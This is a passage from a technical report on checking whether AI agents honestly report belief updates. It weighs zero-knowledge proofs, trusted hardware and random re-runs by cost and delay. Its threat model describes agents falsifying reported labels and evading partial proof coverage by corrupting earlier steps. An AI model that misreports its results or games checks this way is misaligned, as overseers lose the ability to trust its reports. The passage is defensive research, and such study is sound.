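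A router can reduce the number of samples by supplying the randomness, since the agent then has far fewer chances to retry. Song's setting for this case needs 153 samples at the default threshold, for a weaker target of about one failure in a million. A newer version of the prover completed such a proof for Qwen3-0.6B in 450 seconds on a larger GPU and reduced the proof's size to 8 mebibytes. Song hasn't yet shown that this version hides the model's private data.

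### When one wrong step decides the belief

FlashProve-Next mainly targets providers that save money by doing less computation than they charge for, which usually makes a large part of the run wrong. An agent that wants to establish a particular belief may be willing to pay for the whole run and falsify one step. Song explicitly says that FlashProve-Next does not promise to catch small changes made to the output after all the computation has been paid for. Changing one word can be enough to falsify a belief update, because the label alone can decide the top set.

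Always proving the last step prevents the simplest kind of false report, in which an agent's model computes "contradicts" but the agent reports "supports". The last anchor in *Seal, Then Sample* proves that the label follows from the final sealed boundary, and the router can do the log-odds arithmetic itself. FlashProve-Next gives similar protection for a one-word answer. The pool then has only two choices, the word and the end marker, so one wrong choice is half the pool and reaches the default threshold. In a longer answer, one wrong word would be too small a share of the pool to reach it.

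The agent could still falsify earlier steps. As Lim and Yong point out, the last anchor can be correct even if the boundary it starts from is false, and a label that follows correctly from false values is still false. Proving the last two pieces would only move the problem back one piece, and the problem would remain until the proof covered everything back to the prompt. Proving five random pieces in TinyLlama would miss a single false piece among the candidates 89% of the time. By the penalty formula for random re-runs, the agent's owner would have to stand to lose more than eight times what the false update is worth to be deterred.

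Partial coverage is more useful as a first check that the router can extend. The seal fixes every boundary, so the router can later require proofs of the remaining pieces without the agent being able to revise the run. With two hypotheses and a label that multiplies or divides the odds by four, the router can calculate in advance whether the label could change the top set. If the current belief is between 20% and 80%, it could, so the router should require proofs of every piece. An agent at 99% could fall no lower than 96%, so a random sample may be enough for that round. This rule depends on the old belief and the event, not on the agent's report. As with random re-runs, a full check should also go back to the last update that the router fully checked.

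For TinyLlama, proving every piece takes 21 minutes instead of less than five. The agent must also keep the trace and meet a deadline for the later proofs, which Lim and Yong's software doesn't yet enforce. Even when every piece is proved, the constraints for some normalisation steps accept a small range of values. Lim and Yong haven't shown that every value in that range leads to the same output, so if two labels are nearly tied, either could still pass.

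## What overhead is prohibitive

Proving every piece of a TinyLlama run takes 21 minutes. That is far too long for an agent sorting headlines, but could be acceptable for one that helps decide whether to withdraw a drug. Alqithami leaves open how much overhead is too much. No single limit suits every case, because the answer depends on how much harm a false update would do and on whether someone trustworthy could repeat the calculation instead.

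The table compares the checks for a single update. The figures come from different models and machines, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Check | What it guarantees | Who must be trusted | Who can verify | Are inputs private? | Delay before acceptance | Prover cost | Verifier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router recomputes a small operator | Exact update | The router | Anyone with the full log | No | Under 1 ms with one signed token | None | 49 operations for ten hypotheses |
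| Router checks limits on the change | Change stays within the limits | The router | Anyone with the log | The operator is, the beliefs aren't | Under 1 ms | None | About 30 operations |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a small operator | Exact update | The proof system and its software | Anyone | Yes | 4–14 s in a zkVM (estimate) | The same 4–14 s of computing | About 15 ms |
| Full proof of a model run | Exact run of the integer model | The proof system and its software | Anyone | Depends on the system | 92.5 s plus verification (Sable, 4,096 text tokens) | About 40 to 250 times the run | 19 s on one core (Sable) |
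| Trusted hardware | The attested program produced the state | Manufacturer, firmware suppliers, host of the machine | Anyone who accepts the manufacturer's certificates | Yes, unless an attack succeeds | A slightly slower run and one signature | Up to 39% of a GPU's throughput | 50–90 µs |
| Random re-runs at 5% | 5% chance of catching one false update | The auditor and whoever enforces the penalty | The auditor | No | None, if acceptance is provisional | Storing the records | 5% of the original computing |
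| Proofs of five random pieces (TinyLlama) | 11% chance of catching one false piece | The proof system and the source of the draw | Anyone who trusts the draw | Not in the prototype | About 4.6 minutes | 22% of a full proof | 1.7 s |
| Revealing random values (Llama 2 13B) | Likely to catch errors that affect many values | The source of the draw | Anyone with the weights | No | About 0.1 s | 1% of the run | 12 ms |

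The router's checks add almost no overhead because the parties trust the router and let it see the beliefs. Zero-knowledge proofs add more, but they are the only method that lets outsiders verify an exact update without seeing the inputs or trusting a chip manufacturer. Some proof systems add much of this overhead without keeping the inputs private, as Song points out about the prototype of *Seal, Then Sample*.

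### The choice of denominator

Suppose an operator runs in one microsecond, an agent's whole turn takes five seconds, and a proof of the update takes two seconds. The proof takes two million times as long as the operator, but it makes the turn only 40% longer. The 40% is the overhead that matters to the people running the agents, because they wait for whole turns. The two-million-fold ratio may matter to someone designing a proof system.

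The choice of denominator matters much less when the operator is a language model. Suppose the model takes one second of a five-second turn to label a passage, and proving the run takes 50 times as long. The proof adds 50 seconds, so the turn takes 55 seconds instead of five. Dividing the proving time by the turn's original length instead of the operator's running time reduces the ratio from 50 to 10, whereas in the previous example it reduced the ratio by a factor of five million. The reduction is much smaller here because the operator takes up a fifth of the turn.

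The choice of baseline can change the overhead ratio severalfold, even for the same model run. Solberg gives enough timings to compare Sable's 92.5-second proof with three baselines. SGLang is a program for serving language models, here with 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

| What the proof is compared with | Time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt and writing 16 text tokens in Sable's own engine | 1.86 s | 50 |
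| The same work in SGLang | about 1.06 s | about 90 |
| Reading the prompt only, in SGLang | 0.46 s | about 200 |

Song's ratio of 71 to 93 for FlashProve uses prompt reading as its baseline, so it should be compared with Sable's 200, not its 50. The models, prompt lengths and GPUs also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that FlashProve is twice as efficient. Prompt reading is the fairer baseline when the model outputs a one-word label, because it does little else.

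The overhead ratio can also fall while proving time rises. Xia and colleagues took 33.6 seconds to prove one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 text tokens, 341 times as long as the ordinary computation. Doubling the input raised the proving time to 47.8 seconds but lowered the ratio to 249, because the ordinary computation time grew by a larger factor. Some published ratios are wrong. noze found that *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, describes a slowdown of about 1,000 times, although its timings of 0.6 seconds to prove and 0.008 seconds to compute give a ratio of 75.

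For a belief update, then, it is safer to state overhead in seconds per round and cents per update, and to give a ratio only with the two times used to calculate it.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth using if it costs less per update than having a trusted party repeat the calculation, and also less than the expected loss it prevents:

$$C < R \qquad \text{and} \qquad C < p \, d \, V$$

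C is the cost of the check, R the cost of trusted recomputation, p the probability that an update would be false without the check, d the share of false updates that the check stops, and V the loss from one false update. C should include the verifier's work, a share of any set-up, and the harm done when the check rejects an honest update. This harm can be small. Song's target is for an honest provider to fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million.

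R should include the cost of giving the trusted party the inputs and the model. If that party can't get them at all, recomputation is impossible and only the expected loss matters.

For log-odds arithmetic with public inputs, R is so close to zero that almost nothing can cost less. The worked cases therefore use a model that reads 4,096 text tokens. At Solberg's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, an ordinary run or a re-run in Sable's engine costs 0.13 cents, and a full proof costs 6.4 cents. An enclave that reduces throughput by 17%, as in one of the H100 tests, raises the cost of a run by a fifth, or 0.03 cents. If setting up the enclave takes 44 seconds and is spread over 200 updates, the total extra cost is about 0.04 cents per update.

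In a low-stakes case, agents tag news claims for an internal digest. A false tag costs $1 to correct, and one update in 1,000 would be false, so the expected loss is 0.1 cents per update. A proof costs 64 times the expected loss, and even a re-run costs slightly too much. The enclave's cost is acceptable, at less than half the expected loss. Its weakness against physical attacks hardly matters here because a dollar is too little to motivate an attack on a processor.

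If the same model labels evidence for a $10,000 decision, with the same one-in-1,000 chance of a false update, the expected loss rises to $10. A proof now costs far less than the loss it prevents, but it still isn't worth buying if a trusted party can re-run the model for 0.13 cents. The proof is the better choice when nobody suitable can have the model or the inputs. An enclave on the owner's premises is less attractive than before, because $10,000 could pay for an attack. If the enclave stopped only half of the false updates, the expected loss would still be $5. Spending 6.4 cents to remove that loss with a proof would be worthwhile, even if the price rose tenfold.

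Sable would not suit an owner who needs to keep the weights secret. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so the owner would need a system that hides them, such as FlashProve.

The rule also clarifies what random sampling is for. Suppose all updates carry the same stakes, and an auditor re-runs a share q of them before anyone acts. The net gain per update is

$$q\,(pV - R)$$

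Re-running every update gains more than re-running 5% if pV is larger than R, but if pV is smaller, even re-running 5% loses money. Sampling is worthwhile because of the penalty, which makes cheating rarer, including on the updates that nobody re-runs. Without an enforceable penalty, the auditor would do better to re-run all the important updates and ignore the rest.

### Delay and total load

A check can pass the cost test and still be too slow. If n agents finish a round together and share g provers, and each proof takes t seconds, the last proof is ready after

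$$\lceil n/g \rceil \, t$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the parties allow ten seconds per round for 25 agents. If each zkVM proof takes four seconds, they need at least 13 provers, each making at most two proofs. One shared prover would take 100 seconds. A 14-second proof exceeds the limit even if every agent has its own machine. Sable also exceeds it, and running separate proofs on more GPUs doesn't make any single proof faster.

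With a GPU for each agent, Sable would add about 12 minutes of proving to an eight-round discussion. Many high-stakes decisions could wait that long. The router might then become the bottleneck, since it would receive 3.3 gibibytes of data and one processor core would need eight minutes to verify the 25 proofs from each round. With 25 cores, verification would take about 19 seconds.

Proving several updates together lowers the cost per update but lengthens the wait. With four sequences of 4,096 text tokens in one Sable proof, each sequence costs 4.4 cents instead of 6.4, but the wait is 253 seconds instead of 92.5. Eight sequences didn't fit in the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory.

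Without a shared router, verification work grows much faster with the number of agents. If every agent verifies every other agent's proofs, 25 agents perform 600 verifications per round and 4,800 over eight rounds. This takes a total of 72 seconds of computing across the 25 machines at 15 milliseconds per verification, or 25 hours at Sable's 19 seconds. With 100 agents, eight rounds require 79,200 verifications, more than 16 times as many for four times the agents.

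Generating proofs in the background removes the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. In FlashProve-Next, the provider answers at once and proves the answer later. A router that adopted this approach would have to accept updates provisionally, undo any that failed verification, and have enough provers to keep up. If 25 agents each complete a five-second turn, they produce five updates a second. At two seconds per proof, that would require ten provers. Proofs like Sable's would require 463 GPUs, and with fewer the queue would grow for as long as the agents kept talking. Background proving therefore suits short discussions with quiet periods between them, or a policy that selects only a few updates for proof.

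### Limits that researchers have stated

The clearest published limit concerns training. In their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that verification must cost a single-digit percentage of the training run and that doubling the cost would be unacceptable, because each percentage point adds $1 million to a $100 million run. They also report an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would raise the cost of that run to $50 trillion.

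They expect their design to add about 2% to 10%. Most of this comes from making the GPUs give identical results every time (1.6% to 8.2%), and the rest from fingerprinting intermediate values (0.5% to 1.5%). The upper end barely meets their target, and the figures exclude the overhead of the proofs themselves. The estimate for determinism comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, while the design is meant for a 405-billion-parameter model. One common way of splitting large models across GPUs would also add more overhead until someone writes a special communication routine for it. By comparison, a fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues describe has a reported overhead of 11% to 36%. It commits to intermediate states and re-runs sampled blocks in trusted hardware.

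A percentage limit is a poor guide for belief updates, where the stakes can be thousands of times larger than the computing bill. It makes sense when computation is the main expense. A 5% limit on a 0.13-cent model run would allow less than a hundredth of a cent for checking, which would rule out most of the checks in the table. In the high-stakes case, the $10 expected loss would justify spending more than 7,000 times the price of the run.

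*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) focuses on delay instead. The design uses trusted hardware to accept results provisionally in under a second, then allows challenges and occasional zero-knowledge spot checks. In simulations it kept 99% of the throughput of a centralised service and added $0.07 per query. That is about the price of a Sable proof for 4,096 text tokens, so the reason to choose this design is its speed.

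Ansari's taxonomy, dated 10 September 2026, is much more negative about proofs. It describes their overhead for frontier models as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability" and rates them as requiring research, which on its scale means roughly five to ten years. It estimates two to three years for trusted hardware, mainly because AI companies have not built it into their products. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also calls the overhead of existing provers prohibitive.

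Ansari's verdict still holds for a provider that wants to prove every response, because proofs that take 50 to 200 times the ordinary computation would dominate its costs. It doesn't hold for an occasional update that protects a $10,000 decision, where 6.4 cents is trivial. Anthropic suggests another use of this kind, checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

The evidence behind the rating was also out of date. Ansari refers to research demonstrations on small models, but zkLLM had produced proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024. Attestable had announced its result for a 31-billion-parameter model a month before the taxonomy appeared. In November, Anthropic, one of the four vendors Ansari surveyed, published FlashProve's proofs for a 401-billion-parameter model.

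These systems still have tight length limits. FlashProve's windows hold up to 1,024 text tokens, and Sable ran out of memory on a 32,000-token sequence. "Requires research" is still a fair description for frontier models that read long documents. Ansari's "near-term" category, for technology that exists but needs integration or scaling up, is now a better fit for a labelling model with a short prompt.

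### Matching the check to the stakes

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries first proposed in August 2025, matches the level of verification to the value at risk instead of setting a fixed overhead. It provides separate registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback, and validators' verdicts on agents' work. Its examples range from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. Client feedback may be enough for a pizza order. For more serious tasks, the options include re-execution by validators who have put down a deposit, zero-knowledge proofs of model runs, and attestations from trusted hardware.

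A belief-revision contract could use the same idea and specify a check for each range of stakes. ERC-8004 doesn't set the boundaries between ranges, but the break-even rule can provide them. If one update in 1,000 is false, a 6.4-cent proof that stops every false update pays for itself when a false update would cost more than $64. A 0.13-cent re-run pays for itself above $1.30. The boundaries fall as cheating becomes more likely, so a group of rival firms should set them lower than a company that runs all the agents itself.

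Proofs and trusted hardware have different weaknesses, so the check a contract requires should depend on the likely attacker as well as the sum at risk.

ERC-8004 also leaves rewards and penalties to each validation scheme, and it lets the agent's owner request validation and choose the validator. For belief updates, the contract or a random draw should choose the validator, as with an auditor. The router should determine the stakes, so an agent can't understate them to get a weaker check.

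### Missing measurements

Nobody appears to have measured these checks on the same belief-update workload. Alqithami counts operations and validations in simulations, while most of the proof and hardware figures come from ordinary model runs, access control or chat. Xia and colleagues warn that the published overheads in their survey are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level, number format and input length. The shared benchmark they propose, with fixed models and input lengths, would cover inference and training but not agents that exchange evidence.

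A useful test could run Alqithami's setup of 25 agents and eight rounds twice, once with log-odds arithmetic and once with a labelling model. Every check would receive the same evidence tokens and run on the same machines. The test should include short prompts, since Sable's full-model timings start at 4,096 text tokens and a passage to label may have only a few hundred. Overhead that doesn't depend on prompt length, such as opening the commitment to the weights, would be a larger share of the total for short prompts.

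The results should separate one-off overhead from the overhead of each further update. Sable's first proof on a new machine took 1,530 seconds instead of 92, because the software had to compile its GPU code. A benchmark that covered only the later proofs would understate the time for anyone who expected to make just one.

The cost of verifying a belief update should also be compared with the cost of having a trusted router repeat the calculation, which is the centralised alternative. A new proof system can be ten times as fast as the last one and still cost far more than that router. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls for more rigorous and direct cost comparisons between decentralised AI services and their centralised counterparts.

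The hardest number to obtain is the probability that an agent will report a false update. Attack tests such as those on EB-MAS show how a defence performs once an attack has begun, not how often attacks happen. Until better evidence exists, the parties can calculate how common false updates would have to be for a check to be worth its cost. For a $10,000 decision, a 6.4-cent proof that stops every false update is worth its cost if more than about one update in 156,000 would otherwise be false. For a $1 correction, the proof is worth its cost only if more than one update in 16 would otherwise be false.
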